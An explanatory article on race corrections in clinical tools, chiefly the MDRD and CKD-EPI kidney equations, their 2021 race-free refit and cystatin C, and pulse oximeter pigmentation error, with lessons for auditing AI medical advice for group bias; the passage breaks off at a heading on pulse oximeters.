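# What race-corrected clinical algorithms teach about auditing AI advice for bias

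## How group adjustments enter medical tools and AI advice

A clinical algorithm is a formula or computer program that turns a few easily recorded facts about a patient into an estimate that helps a physician decide what to do. For several decades, some of these formulas included the patient's race among those facts. One equation, published in 2009 and widely used in the United States for about a decade, estimates kidney function from creatinine, a substance whose level in the blood rises as kidney function falls. For a 48-year-old man with 1.5 milligrams of creatinine per deciliter, the equation gives a result of 54. If another man has the same age and creatinine level but his record lists him as Black, the equation multiplies the result by 1.159, giving 63. Physicians treat a result that stays below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the same creatinine level would suggest disease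 in the first man but not the second.

Both numbers estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly means injecting a marker and tracking how quickly the body clears it. That is cumbersome, so laboratories usually report an estimate, eGFR, calculated from a blood test. The multiplier of 1.159 is a race correction, which is an adjustment for race written into a clinical formula. Race corrections are one kind of group adjustment, which is any change in a tool's output that depends on a person's group, whether a developer wrote it down or a model learned it from data. We need the wider term because a tool can treat groups differently without mentioning race, and because patients now take medical questions to AI systems that contain no readable formula.

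### Three routes into a tool

The most straightforward way for a group adjustment to enter a tool is as a written term in a formula, as in the kidney equation. The equation's developers gathered patients whose GFR researchers had measured directly, then used regression to find the multipliers that brought the formula's outputs closest to those measurements. At the same creatinine level, Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average, so the formula fitted better with a multiplier for race. Anyone who has the published equation can see the multiplier and argue about it.

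Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, have no term for race, but a group difference enters through the measurement itself. They miss dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts attributes this to makers calibrating the devices on people with lighter skin, in a talk summarized in *History of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms and Their Impact on Achieving Health Equity* (2023), the record of a US National Academies workshop.

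The remaining route is a proxy, an easily recorded measure used in place of the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial score that selected patients for extra help based on their predicted health care costs. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spends less on Black patients. Race appears nowhere in that program's code or the oximeter's, so finding the error requires comparing the output with an independent measure of the patient's condition.

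### What counts as an error

That independent measure is the reference standard, the best available direct measurement for checking an estimate. For eGFR it is measured GFR, and for a pulse oximeter it is a test of blood drawn from an artery. The table below uses invented data to show a tool applied to four people in each of two groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, both groups have the same reference values. Anyone with a reference value below 60 has the disease.

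| | Reference value | Tool's value, group A | Error, group A | Tool's value, group B | Error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 38 | −2 | 45 | +5 |
| Person 2 | 55 | 57 | +2 | 61 | +6 |
| Person 3 | 58 | 57 | −1 | 64 | +6 |
| Person 4 | 80 | 81 | +1 | 83 | +3 |
| **Average error** | | | **0** | | **+5** |

An error is the tool's value minus the reference value. The average error is 0 in group A and +5 in group B, so the differential bias, which is the gap between those averages, is 5 points. (Kidney studies often report the median error instead of the mean, and some subtract the tool's value from the reference value, which flips the sign.) Missed cases are people with the disease whom the tool places on the healthy side of the line. Group A has none, while group B has two among its three ill people, because the tool raises their values from 55 to 61 and from 58 to 64.

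The same average error can lead to different numbers of missed cases. If the ill members of group B had all had reference values around 40, the same 5-point error would not have caused any of them to be missed. The effect of a bias on patients depends on how many of them have values near a threshold and on how physicians use that threshold.

If the tool's owner lowers every result by 2.5 points, the average errors become −2.5 and +2.5. This looks more even, but the differential bias is still 5, because making the same change for everyone cannot close a gap between groups. Subtracting 5 points from group B alone would close the gap and, in this table, also find both missed cases. This is the simplest form of the statistical argument for group adjustments. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the reference values are right, that these few people resemble the patients who will later use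 the tool, and that "group B" is a sensible way to sort people.

### What race stands in for

Race often serves as a rough proxy for ancestry. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, compared the genomes of 230,016 unrelated Americans with their self-reported race and ethnicity. They found gradients of genetic variation rather than separate clusters matching the categories, and about 93 percent of the variance lay within racial and ethnic groups. Participants who identified as Black or African American had 83 percent African ancestry on average, but 483 of them, about 1 percent, had at least half European ancestry. Among Hispanic or Latino participants, average African ancestry ranged from 4 percent in New Mexico to 32 percent in New York. West-Central African and East African ancestry had opposite associations with body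 mass index, so a single coefficient for "Black" can average over opposing influences.

Race becomes a less reliable guide to biology as the question gets more specific. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) illustrates this with sickle cell disease. The sickle cell trait protects against malaria, and its distribution follows the history of malaria across many countries and racial categories, though Americans commonly think of the disease as a Black one. Race also correlates in the United States with income, discrimination and exposure to pollution, all of which affect health, but a race label doesn't show which of these have affected a given patient.

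Those correlations are also why race is often a useful predictor. A label loosely correlated with many causes of illness will often improve a regression even if it doesn't cause illness itself. Some of the correlations involve ancestry. Gouveia and colleagues found that ancestry remained associated with height and body mass index after they adjusted for social and environmental factors.

Sometimes nobody knows why a measurement differs between racial groups. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease and found creatinine 10.7 percent higher in Black participants than in others of the same age, sex and measured GFR. The usual explanation had been a difference in muscle, which releases creatinine. But adding body composition and related measurements to the model only reduced the race coefficient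 from 12.8 to 8.7 percent, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. For cystatin C, another substance in blood that tracks kidney function, the difference between the groups was just 0.03 percent, so testing it instead avoids the gap.

### The 2020 survey

People first objected to race corrections one tool at a time. In 2017 medical students at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston persuaded its laboratory to stop reporting eGFR by race. Others questioned the correction in lung-function tests or in a guideline on urinary infections in small children. Darshali Vyas, one of the Boston students, later told the National Academies workshop that her lecturers had taught that race was a social construct and not a reliable guide to genetic difference. She said it bothered her to then see physicians on the wards use tools that adjusted for race.

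Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, put these cases side by side. Their table, which they call partial, lists thirteen tools from eight specialties, among them:

- a heart failure score that adds three points of risk for any patient who is not Black;
- a calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean section, which lowers the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women;
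- a kidney stone score that gives 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, although a later validation study found that the race item did not predict stones;
- a heart surgery calculator that raises the estimated risk of death in one low-risk bypass operation from 0.492 to 0.586 percent when the user changes the patient's race from white to Black.

Most of the corrections in the table make Black patients look healthier or at lower risk, which could mean less testing and later treatment. The surgical calculator instead makes them look more fragile, which could steer them away from an operation. In nearly every row, the harm is inferred from the direction of the correction and worded with "may" or "could". The survey showed that race corrections were common and had little justification, but it did not measure how many patients they hurt.

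Its more lasting contribution was to replace a string of disputes with the question of whether a correlation between race and an outcome justifies putting race into a tool that guides care. Vyas and colleagues grant that the developers followed "a defensible empirical logic" but fault them for stopping there. The study behind the birth calculator found that marital status and insurance type also correlated with success, but of these factors, only race and ethnicity went into the formula. Vyas and colleagues propose that physicians ask whether the evidence for any race correction is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference, and whether using the correction would relieve or worsen health inequities.

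Defenders of some race corrections reject the demand for a mechanism. A variable can make a forecast more accurate without being a cause, and the surgeons who built the bypass calculator kept race in it while stating that they did not know what explained its association with outcomes. Defenders of the kidney correction warned that dropping it could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment of Black patients. Vyas and colleagues answer that, while the cause remains uncertain, medicine should favor practices that may reduce inequities over those that may add to them. This is a judgment about which mistake is worse, so a better regression would not settle it.

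### Where an assistant's group differences come from

An assistant is a conversational AI system that gives advice to patients, clinicians or the public. It runs on a large language model, a program trained to predict text. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network guesses the next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training software shifts the weights slightly to make the correct one more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Developers then train it to respond to questions, using sample answers and people's ratings of answers.

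A language model can learn a group adjustment from its training text without anyone deciding to include one. If passages about creatinine often give a higher eGFR for Black patients, the model becomes likely to give a higher eGFR when a question mentions creatinine and a Black patient. When a professional society withdraws a formula, the textbooks and articles that taught it stay in circulation, and many of the tools stay in use. In a brief on California, the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society describes a "long tail" of lesser-known race-based tools that remain in record software, laboratory ranges and departmental protocols, with no consistent inventory. The emergency physician Jennifer Tsai told the National Academies workshop that in a review of preclinical lectures, 96 percent of the slides presented race as biological, either openly or by implication.

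Medical records are another, less visible source of bias. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) points out that algorithms trained on records may reproduce past underdiagnosis and undertreatment. Insurance status or a pattern of other illnesses can also act as a proxy for race after developers have removed race itself. Text can therefore contain bias from all three sources at once. A textbook may print the correction, a chart may include a falsely reassuring oxygen reading, and a sparse record may suggest good health when the patient had poor access to a doctor.

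It is hard to study how far models pick up group differences from text because, as *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) observes, developers rarely disclose their training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models on known text. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained three types of model on each of three collections: one of medical and scientific literature and two of general web text. They had the nine models complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people of different ethnic groups, and scored the tone. Models trained on the medical collection generally wrote more neutrally than Wikipedia, especially about European Americans, while those trained on one of the web collections tended to be more positive about every group. Since the model types stayed the same, the text is the most likely reason for the difference. However,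 tone in short biographical sentences is quite different from medical advice, and the training runs were small compared with those behind commercial assistants.

A model's associations can also differ from those in its training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested ClinicalBERT, an older and smaller language model for medical text, on 98 sentence templates from clinical notes, varying the patient's race and gender. Of the statistically significant associations it found, 65.6 percent contradicted the patterns in the hospital notes used for comparison. For Black patients, 80 percent did. The paper concludes that the model amplifies bias internally, but some of these associations may have come from the general text on which developers trained the model before they trained it on hospital notes. Either way, inspecting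 a set of medical records for bias would not have predicted this model's associations.

It is hard to check an AI assistant for racial bias by inspecting the model. Someone who distrusts the kidney equation can replace its race multiplier, 1.159, with 1 and see exactly which results change. An assistant has no single number to replace. Whatever it has learned about race is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, and researchers need special methods to find it. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports one such search, which found a feature inside an open model that responds strongly to the term "African-American" in hospital discharge summaries. The feature shows that the model registers race, but does not by itself show that race changes the model's advice.

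Finding group differences in AI advice requires looking at the answers. *Dr. Bias* (2025) simulated patients of different sex, age and ethnicity asking the same medical questions, and found that Indigenous and intersex patients received advice that was harder to read. Leaving race out of the question may not prevent such differences, because the identity cue, the detail from which the model can infer a person's group, may be only a first name. The kidney equation is simpler in this respect, since a user who ignores the race term gets the uncorrected result.

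## Kidney equations: reading the formula and checking it against measurement

The race multiplier in kidney equations comes from a trial of low-protein diets, Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD). The trial measured GFR directly in people with kidney disease, so its researchers had both a creatinine level and a reference standard for an unusually large group of patients. In 1999 they used 1,628 of these patients to build a formula that any laboratory could apply to a blood sample. They fitted a regression to 1,070 patients, choosing among 16 candidate predictors, and checked the result on the other 558. Black patients had a higher measured GFR than others with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the formula multiplied their estimated GFR by 1.180.

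The race multiplier changed across the versions of the formula listed in *Kidney function estimation equations* (Khader, Kamath and colleagues, 2025). The original formula also used blood levels of urea and albumin, which a shorter version left out in 2000. The shorter version's multiplier was 1.21, and it became 1.212 in 2006 when the researchers recalibrated the formula for standardized creatinine tests.

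*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) reports that trial staff assigned race by skin color and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 other patients as white. To support the race term, the 1999 paper cited earlier research showing that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". This became the usual explanation for the higher creatinine, but Mohottige and colleagues object that the cited studies used convenience samples and had no validated way of measuring muscle.

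At the time, the term looked like an advance. The best-known earlier formula, from 1976, was based on data from 249 men in hospital, whereas the MDRD trial included women and Black patients. The new formula was also more accurate than the 1976 one in a separate trial of Black Americans with high blood pressure, the African American Study of Kidney Disease and Hypertension (AASK).

In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published the successor to the MDRD equation, with a race multiplier of 1.159. The group pooled data on 8,254 people from ten studies, 31.5 percent of them Black, partly to improve on MDRD at higher levels of kidney function. It described age, sex and race as surrogates for muscle mass and other influences on creatinine, but the model included no measurement of muscle.

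The Black participants in this pool differed from the others in more than race. AASK, which enrolled only Black patients with hypertension and none with diabetes, supplied 1,807 of them. In the whole pool, 11 percent of Black participants had diabetes, compared with 37 percent of non-Black participants, and 3 percent were candidates to donate a kidney, compared with 17 percent. A regression that adjusts only for age and sex can't separate race from differences like these. But these differences probably don't explain the whole race coefficient. Hsu and colleagues still found a coefficient of 12.8 percent in a single research program whose Black and non-Black participants had nearly the same average age and measured GFR.

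### The formulas and one patient

The CKD-EPI researchers fitted their model to logarithms, so each factor in the published equation multiplies the others. With S for the creatinine level in milligrams per deciliter, the 2009 equation is:

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.9929^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}]$$

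The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The curve bends at κ because the min and max terms apply the exponent α below that creatinine level and −1.209 above it. The result is in milliliters per minute, scaled to a body surface area of 1.73 square meters.

In 2021 the group refitted the model to the same 8,254 people without a race variable:

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\ [\text{if female}]$$

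Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, and κ stays the same. Taking a variable out of a regression changes the other coefficients, so the 2021 equation differs from the 2009 equation in more than the missing 1.159 multiplier. For a 48-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5, the 2009 equation gave 63 if he was Black and 54 if he was not. The 2021 equation gives 57 in both cases.

The difference matters most near a threshold. In the United States, a patient can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when eGFR falls to 20 or below. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, dividing by 0.9 gives 4, and 4 to the power −1.209 is about 0.187. The age factor, 0.9929 to the power 55, is about 0.676. Multiplying both by 141 gives 17.8, so he qualifies. If his record lists him as Black, the last factor raises the result to 20.7, and he doesn't qualify. The table adds the other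 equations and shows the creatinine level at which he would qualify under each.

| Equation | His eGFR at a creatinine of 3.6 | Creatinine at which his eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD (2006 version), not Black | 17.7 | 3.24 |
| MDRD (2006 version), Black | 21.4 | 3.82 |
| CKD-EPI 2009, not Black | 17.8 | 3.27 |
| CKD-EPI 2009, Black | 20.7 | 3.70 |
| CKD-EPI 2021, everyone | 19.1 | 3.47 |

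Consumer Reports' *Medical algorithms have a race problem* describes a real patient, Eli, whose laboratory report put his GFR at 20 "if not African American" and 24 "if African American". The lower number would have qualified him for the waiting list.

The race term is a multiplier, so it adds more points at higher levels of kidney function. It adds about 3 points to a result of 18 and about 14 to a result of 90.

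### From a hospital laboratory to a national task force

In March 2017, Beth Israel Deaconess became the first hospital to drop the race term, after medical students pressed for the change. A team at Brigham and Women's Hospital later removed the multiplier from the results of 2,225 Black patients with chronic kidney disease. A third of them, 743 people, moved to a more severe stage. Of these, 64 met the criterion for transplant referral, and none was on the waiting list. The recalculation shows how many decisions could depend on the multiplier. But it compares one formula with another, so it can't show how many of the 743 really had more advanced disease.

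In 2019 the nephrologist Nwamaka Eneanya and two coauthors asked physicians, in the medical journal JAMA, to reconsider the consequences of using race to estimate kidney function. Critics argued that the multiplier delayed diagnosis and referral for Black Americans, who develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of white Americans. They also objected to correcting for a difference that nobody could explain. Some patients also had doubts. Durham (2025), in *Is the patient Black?*, interviewed Craig Merritt, who learned to read his laboratory results after a diagnosis in 2000 and noticed the separate figure for Black patients. His doctors told him only that this was how the calculation worked. More hospitals dropped the term after the 2020 survey of race corrections appeared. Some gave everyone the result for non-Black patients, without good evidence of how accurate it was.

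Defenders replied that the term captured something real about creatinine, even if its cause was unclear. They argued that removing it would give Black patients an estimate fitted to other people, which could create new disparities. An eGFR that is too low can lead a physician to withhold a drug or scan the patient could safely have had.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) announced a joint task force on the question. Its members included patients, nephrologists, laboratory specialists and an expert on drug dosing. Its 2021 interim report, *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues), set out both positions and acknowledged that no research had conclusively traced disparities in kidney care to the race term. The task force also warned that the effects of a change were "unknown and could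 be profound" (quoted in Healio, *NKF-ASN task force outlines challenges with GFR measurement and race*, 2021).

The two sponsors' leaders had already declared in March 2021 that equations should not include race. They wanted a substitute that was accurate, representative, unbiased and standardized, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function*. Creatinine alone could not meet all of those conditions, because if two groups have different creatinine levels at the same GFR, a formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex has to be wrong on average for at least one of them.

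Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, the final report, explain how the task force chose. Over ten months it identified 26 approaches, narrowed them to five and judged those on six attributes:

- whether the blood test was available and standardized;
- how easily laboratories could adopt the approach;
- how diverse the people used to develop the equation were;
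- how well its results matched measured GFR;
- what it would do to care, research and the tracking of disease in the population;
- how well it served patients' concerns.

Accuracy was therefore only one of six considerations, which helps explain the decision that followed.

### Testing the alternatives against measured GFR

The CKD-EPI group, four of whose researchers also sat on the task force, supplied much of the evidence on accuracy. In 2021 it tested its old and refitted equations on a validation set of 4,050 people from 12 studies, of whom 579 (14.3 percent) were Black. The table shows each equation's median error, with a plus sign for an overestimate of GFR, and the share of its estimates within 30 percent of the measured value, a standard test of accuracy.

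| Equation | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | Differential bias | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, 2009, with race term | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, 2009, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, 2021 refit | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C alone, 2012 | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
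| Both markers, 2012, with race term | +2.5 | +0.6 | 1.9 | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Both markers, 2012, race term deleted | −3.4 | +0.6 | 4.0 | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Both markers, 2021 refit | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

The old equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants, as critics had suspected. Deleting the race term turned that overestimate of 3.7 into an underestimate of 7.1. The refit equation roughly halved the underestimate but overestimated kidney function in non-Black participants by 3.9. The difference in bias between the two groups rose from 3.2 (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) under the old equation to 7.6 (5.6 to 9.5) under the refit one, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

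Refitting could not narrow the gap, because a formula without race shifts both groups together. If a laboratory deletes the race term and then adds 3.4 points to everyone's result, the errors become −3.7 in Black participants and +3.9 in the others, almost exactly those of the refitted equation. Without a race variable, the fitted equation falls between the two groups, at a point that depends on each group's share of the data. The researchers checked this by varying the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100 percent, which changed the error in each group but not the gap between them. The two errors were nearly equal in size partly because 31.5 percent of the original participants were Black.

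The old equation's overestimate is less certain than the gap in bias between the groups. Laboratories measure GFR directly by several methods, which don't agree perfectly. When the researchers adjusted for those differences, the old equation was unbiased in Black participants and underestimated GFR in the others, but the gap stayed the same. The choice of reference method can therefore change which group appears to get the wrong result.

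### Adopting the equation with the larger gap

The task force recommended that every US laboratory adopt the refitted creatinine equation immediately. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* explains that the equation left race out of both the calculation and the report, that its development included a diverse group of people, and that laboratories could start using it at once. The task force also judged its accuracy acceptable and its likely consequences not disproportionate for any one group. In the American Society of Nephrology's 2021 announcement, Cynthia Delgado, a task force chair, said the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". In 2022, Miller, Kaufman and colleagues gave laboratories practical guidance on the switch in *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations*.

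The numbers partly support this. Under the old equation, 85.1 percent of estimates for Black participants fell within 30 percent of measured GFR, compared with 89.5 percent for other participants. Under the new equation, the shares were 87.2 and 86.5 percent, so large errors were about equally common in both groups. The improvement for Black participants could be due to chance, and the gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell for everyone else. Still, someone who defines fairness as an equal risk of a large error could reasonably prefer the new equation.

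The direction of the error also matters. An overestimate can hide kidney disease, and the old equation's overestimates occurred mainly in the group with the highest rate of kidney failure. An underestimate is more likely to lead to extra tests and earlier referral. A supporter of the change would accept some loss of statistical accuracy to move Black patients from overestimates to underestimates. The realistic alternative in many hospitals was also worse, since some had already deleted the race term and were reporting values too low by a median of 7.1.

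Hsu and colleagues, however, wrote that their data did not support removing the race coefficient from equations that use creatinine, because doing so would add systematic errors, particularly for Black patients. Among the Black participants in their validation sample, the model underestimated GFR by a median of 4.0 when it omitted race and 1.1 when it included race. The share of estimates within 10 percent of the measured value was 31 percent without race and 42 percent with it. They noted that differences of this size can affect when physicians stop the diabetes drug metformin, withhold contrast dye for a scan or begin dialysis.

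Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old equation more directly. He argues that its critics compared its two outputs for the same creatinine level, when they should have compared patients with the same measured GFR. On that comparison, he says, the race term gave Black and non-Black patients the same treatment recommendations. The validation data partly support him. For Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, the old equation's estimates still differed by about 3 points, but the new equation's differ by more than 7.

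Williams also stresses the effect on everyone else, because most of the people the new equation reclassifies are not Black. The CKD-EPI group projected that about 620,000 more Black adults and about 3.15 million fewer non-Black adults would count as having chronic kidney disease. Williams gives a projection of 5.51 million for the non-Black decrease. Some of these people will have had healthy kidneys, but an equation that overestimates GFR will also miss some who are ill. The CKD-EPI researchers acknowledged that the new differential bias could lead to systematic differences in care.

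The critics are right on the narrow point that the race-free equation does not give the same number to people with the same kidney function. Its supporters have to defend it on other grounds, mainly that the remaining errors are tolerable and that a medical test should not require anyone to decide who is Black. No validation study can settle how much those reasons should count.

### The objection from European laboratories

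European laboratories had much less reason to adopt the new American equation. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine advised its members to keep the 2009 equation without the race multiplier. In its position statement, *The new, race-free, Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Consortium (CKD-EPI) equation* (Delanaye, Schaeffner and colleagues, 2022), the federation noted that Europe had no race correction to remove, because European recommendations already advised against it. Switching to the American equation would only have raised the overestimate of kidney function for most patients from 0.5 to 3.9. One study calculated that the switch would lower the prevalence of chronic kidney disease in Denmark by 25 percent.

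The statement also cites evidence that weakens the biological reading of the race term. Studies of Black people in Europe, Africa and Brazil found that the 2009 equation was more accurate without the multiplier. In the US validation set, however, removing it produced the largest error of any option. If the multiplier reflected a trait that Black people share everywhere, it should have improved accuracy in all of these populations. It seems instead to reflect something about the Americans in the original studies, which could involve ancestry, diet, illness or how the studies recruited people. This is a strong argument against using the correction outside the US, but it doesn't show that the correction was inaccurate for Black Americans.

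Delanaye and colleagues suggest another equation for Europe, from the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC). It compares a patient's creatinine with Q, the median creatinine level in the population the laboratory serves. A laboratory serving a population with a higher median would enter a higher Q, so the same creatinine result would give a higher eGFR. The equation has no race term, but a population-specific Q is still a group adjustment. Its advantage is that anyone can measure and check Q locally. But someone still has to decide which population a patient belongs to, which is difficult in a city whose residents have ancestors from many parts of the world.

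The disagreement has continued. Delanaye (2024) describes the American equation as underestimating GFR in Black people and overestimating it in others "by design". The 2024 international guideline from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO) encouraged using regional equations. The *Recommendations for European laboratories based on the KDIGO 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* (2024) therefore favor the EKFC equation over the American one.

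### Cystatin C

A different blood test avoids much of this argument. Hsu and colleagues looked for a replacement for race in the estimate, starting with genetic ancestry. Adding the percentage of a participant's African ancestry improved the creatinine equation about as much as adding race, with a median underestimate of 1.3 in Black participants. That result doesn't prove a genetic cause, because ancestry in the United States is also correlated with income and other social conditions. Sequencing or genotyping every patient who needs a kidney test would also be impractical.

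They then looked for the cause of the higher creatinine levels. Besides body composition, they examined how much creatinine the kidneys' tubules secrete, which didn't differ by race, and how much protein participants ate, which was lower among Black participants. Neither could explain the higher levels, and the creatinine equation still needed race or ancestry to be unbiased.

Equations based on cystatin C don't need a race term. One that used only cystatin C, age and sex had a median error of 0.3 in both groups. In Black participants, 41 percent of its estimates fell within 10 percent of measured GFR, about the same as with creatinine and a race term. If the race term had corrected for a difference in how kidneys filter blood, that difference should have appeared with both substances. Since it appears only with creatinine, it probably lies in how the body makes or disposes of creatinine.

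The CKD-EPI validation data are consistent with this. Cystatin C alone had a differential bias of only 0.8, though its estimates for individual patients were no more accurate than those from creatinine. Combining the two gave the most accurate individual estimates. The 2021 combined equation has no race term, yet its differential bias of 3.0 is about the same as that of the old creatinine equation, which had one. Just over 90 percent of its estimates fell within 30 percent of the measured value in both Black and non-Black patients. It still overestimates GFR in non-Black patients by 2.9 because it includes creatinine.

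*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies with 44,721 patients. In the six studies that compared Black and non-Black participants, equations based on cystatin C alone overestimated GFR by an average of 0.5 in Black participants and underestimated it by 0.1 in non-Black participants. Creatinine equations ranged from overestimating GFR by 9.0 in Black participants to underestimating it by 12.3. The creatinine average, an underestimate of 2.1, means little because it combines equations that include race with equations that omit it, and their errors partly cancel.

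The meta-analysis is less independent than its size suggests, because its six comparative studies include both the CKD-EPI validation and the study by Hsu and colleagues. Three quarters of the patients came from a single Mayo Clinic study in which 2.5 percent of participants were Black. In one validation, cystatin C overestimated GFR in Black participants by 4.7, and an older equation combining both markers overestimated it by 9.6 in a sample of older adults. The pooled evidence supports the claim that cystatin C needs no race term on average, but a hospital with unusual patients would still need to check whether this holds for them.

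Inflammation, obesity, thyroid disease and steroid drugs can also alter cystatin C levels without any change in the kidneys. The test costs more than a creatinine test, and Hsu and colleagues wanted better standardization between laboratories. Because of these obstacles, the task force did not make cystatin C the first test for everyone. It called for national efforts to make the test routine, especially for confirming results in people with or at risk of kidney disease. Khader and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2025, counted more than 50 estimating equations and still saw a need for regional validation studies.

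### What inspection found and what it missed

The Brigham team needed only the published formula and ordinary medical records to work out which patients the race term moved across a threshold. The formula also uses the same race multiplier for men and women. Delanaye and colleagues cite US studies that found little difference in creatinine between Black and white women, so a multiplier that suits men may be too large for women. Reading the formula can raise that suspicion, but confirming it takes measured GFR in enough Black women, and the 2021 validation set had 140.

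Reading the formula was a poor guide to fixing it. Direct measurements showed that deleting the race term, which looks neutral on paper, left Black Americans with a larger error than any other option. The 2021 equation has no race term, and its differential bias became visible only because researchers compared its output with measured GFR and reported the two groups separately.

Even a comparison with measured GFR is limited by its sample. The Black participants in the 2021 validation set had an average measured GFR of 84, and only 14 of them had a value below 30. The researchers had fitted the equations to data that included 513 Black participants in that range, but 14 people are too few for an independent check near the transplant threshold. The 55-year-old man's result falls near that threshold, at 17.8, 19.1 or 20.7 depending on the equation.

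## Pulse oximeters: an error with no race term in the device

The race multiplier was visible in the published kidney equation. A pulse oximeter converts readings from two wavelengths of light into a percentage, and nobody enters the patient's race, age or name. Its errors differ between groups because of how it does that conversion.

### From two colors of light to a percentage

A pulse oximeter's clip shines red light (a wavelength of about 660 nanometers) and infrared light (about 940) through the fingertip to a sensor. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more infrared and less red light when it is carrying oxygen, and the reverse when it is not. The balance of red and infrared light reaching the sensor therefore indicates the oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen.

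Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, so the device has to pick out the arteries. It does this by looking for the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes more arterial blood into the finger, and the light reaching the sensor dips. For each color, the software divides the size of the dip by the steady level of light, and then it divides the red result by the infrared one:

$$R = \frac{\text{dip}_{\text{red}} / \text{steady}_{\text{red}}}{\text{dip}_{\text{infrared}} / \text{steady}_{\text{infrared}}}$$

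A common textbook approximation converts this ratio, R, to a saturation of (110 − 25R) percent. An R of 0.5 gives 97.5 percent, and an R of 1 gives 85 percent.

Manufacturers calibrate each design on healthy volunteers, because light scatters in tissue in ways that the textbook line doesn't capture. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers draw blood through a catheter in an artery. A laboratory analyzer measures the oxygen saturation of each sample as the reference standard, and the manufacturer fits a curve that converts R to the measured value. The tests usually stop at 70 percent saturation for safety.

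Melanin, the main pigment in skin, doesn't pulse, so in theory its effect should cancel out, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical oximeters for sale, concluded that the cancellation "appears to be insufficient". To see how it should work, suppose the steady red light is 100 units and each pulse lowers it by 2, a ratio of 0.02. If melanin blocks half of the light, the steady level falls to 50 and the dip to 1, so the ratio is still 0.02. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a summary for outside advisers, gives the agency's reasons for its conclusion.

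One likely reason is that the red lamp emits a narrow band of wavelengths instead of a single one. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly, so the light that gets through dark skin is slightly redder on average. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of this redder light, which makes the red dip smaller and lowers R. If a patient's true R is 1 and the shift lowers the measured R by 12 percent, the textbook formula gives a reading of 88 percent instead of 85. The effect should grow as oxygen falls, because more of the hemoglobin is then without oxygen.

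Weak blood flow may also matter. The FDA summary cites a University of California, San Francisco study in which racial differences in accuracy appeared when the pulsing part of the signal was small.

An auditor who searched the device's software would find no race variable, and the calibration curve wouldn't look biased either, since all users share it. Calibrating on light-skinned volunteers helps explain why the errors affect people with darker skin, but adding darker-skinned volunteers wouldn't fix them. If two people with the same saturation produce different values of R, no single curve can be right for both. The kidney researchers ran into the same problem when they refitted their equation without race.

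### Two warnings thirty years apart

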